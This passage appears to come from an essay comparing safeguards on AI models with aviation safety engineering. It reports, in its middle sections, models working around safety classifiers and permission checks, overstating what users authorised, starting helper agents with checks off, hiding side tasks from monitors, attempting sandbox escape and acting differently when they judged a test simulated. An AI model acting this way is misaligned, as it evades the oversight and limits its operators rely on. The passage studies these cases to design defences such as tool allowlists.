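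A physical lock, such as the connector fitted only to floatplanes, can fail too. But engineers can estimate how often random faults happen and add a second check that is unlikely to fail at the same time. A classifier's misses come from its training, so a second copy of the same classifier would miss the same exchanges, much as Ariane 5's backup unit failed on the same flight data as the primary unit.

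Anthropic's access rules are closer to the connector. An ordinary program can check whether an account belongs to a vetted organisation, and engineers can trace and test that program. But the rules only determine which classifiers apply, so every public request to Fable 5 still reaches weights that contain the full cyber ability. Access rules also depend on knowing relevant facts about the user, as the suspension in June showed.

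The classifiers run beside the main model, so a copy of the weights would not include them. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. An aircraft company that installed the weights on its own computers would also need to install the classifiers and confirm that every aircraft had both. Knight Capital's failure to update one server shows that this step can go wrong.

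A company can close every path to a capability only if the model's weights lack it or the system's design prevents it from affecting anything. The clearance reader comes close to the second, because its checker would discard an exploit.

### Misuse and unrequested actions

A model might break into a computer without being asked, because this would help it finish an ordinary task. DO-178C's duty to prevent inadvertent activation is closer to preventing this than to preventing misuse, such as a person asking a model for ransomware, since aircraft crews do not normally try to turn on functions they should not have.

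Anthropic built Fable 5's cyber classifiers mainly to stop misuse. It trained them on examples of people getting prohibited help and on imitations of jailbreaks. Because the classifiers also check the model's output, they might catch an unrequested attack that looked like the attacks in their training data. They are much less likely to stop an unrequested action that looks like routine work, such as changing a maintenance record without approval.

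Anthropic found some unrequested behaviour when it monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started helper agents with permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. All of them served the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own.

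At that rate, a system producing a million outputs a year could have up to 100 such events. The rate counts only events that the monitoring caught. LinuxArena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without alerting a monitoring model. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 13.9 percent of the time with its step-by-step reasoning on and 22 percent with it off. These results measure the model's ability to hide a side task, not how often it tries to hide something in normal use.

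Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated investigations on each of several models, without the classifiers that accompany the public release. Some scenarios set a task that the model could not complete without leaving its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The models sometimes tried to get out, Mythos 5.1 much less readily than Mythos 5, but none succeeded in these simulations. In separate testing by an outside partner, however, Mythos 5.1 read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity.

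These results suggest that an impossible task can trigger unintended functionality, unlike at Knight, where a flag started Power Peg. An airline might create such a task without noticing, for instance by asking a maintenance assistant to close a defect report it doesn't have permission to close. Testers who gave the assistant only tasks it could complete would miss the problem.

Mythos 5 was more willing than the newer models to take harmful actions when it had concluded that it was in a simulation. Aircraft companies do much of their testing in simulators, so a model that behaves differently there could give misleading results. A model that mistook a real aircraft for a simulator could be dangerous.

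In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misaligned actions from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. It said its arguments probably still supported the "very low" rating. An aviation authority would face the same difficulty when reviewing an applicant's argument that a locked function stays off, because that argument is less convincing once similar functions have turned on unexpectedly.

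### Limits on tools and permissions

A language model produces text. It can act on other systems only if another program reads that text and carries out the instruction in it, and engineers can put a lock in that program. Suppose the maintenance assistant should read manuals and draft reports but do nothing else:

```
 1  ALLOWED = {"read_manual", "draft_report"}
 2
 3  def run(call):
 4      if call.tool not in ALLOWED:
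 5          return "refused"
 6      return execute(call)
```

This is ordinary code, and line 1 traces to a requirement. Testers can try every tool on the aircraft company's network to confirm that only two work. If the model tries to order a part, the program blocks the order, whether or not a mechanic requested it. The prompt cannot change this as long as nothing else can alter `ALLOWED` or call the ordering system directly.

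That condition takes work to meet. Mythos 5.1's helper agents show why a permission check does little to restrict a model that can start a process that does not use it. Every process the model starts therefore has to go through the same check. Like the critical settings of a purchased processor, the list has to be protected from changes. It has to be kept where the model cannot write to it, and another program should regularly compare it with a stored copy. If the assistant never needs to order parts, the safest course is to keep the ordering system's password off its computer.

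The tools also have to be narrow. A tool that runs any program the model writes would satisfy line 4 but restore nearly everything the list was meant to exclude. `read_manual` should open only files in one folder, and engineers can write that as a requirement too.

| Safeguard | Misuse by a person | Unrequested action by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Stops many harmful requests | May not apply if the action seems to serve the task |
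| Classifier | Stops most exchanges that resemble its training examples | Stops only actions that look like the blocked subject |
| Access rule | Keeps out people who have not passed vetting | Has no effect once an approved user has set a task |
| Limits on tools and permissions | Stop a person from acting through the model, but not from learning from it | Stop any action outside the limits |

For most jobs in an aircraft, the safeguard in the last row would protect more than the others. Crews and mechanics have little reason to ask for an exploit, and narrow permissions protect even against causes nobody has predicted. Claude Security's human review of suggested repairs adds another limit of this kind, provided the reviewer can recognise a bad repair and the model cannot install it without approval.

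Permissions do not control the contents of an allowed report, so it could still give the wrong torque for a wheel bolt. A conventional program could check that number against the manual if the requirements specify where in the manual to look.
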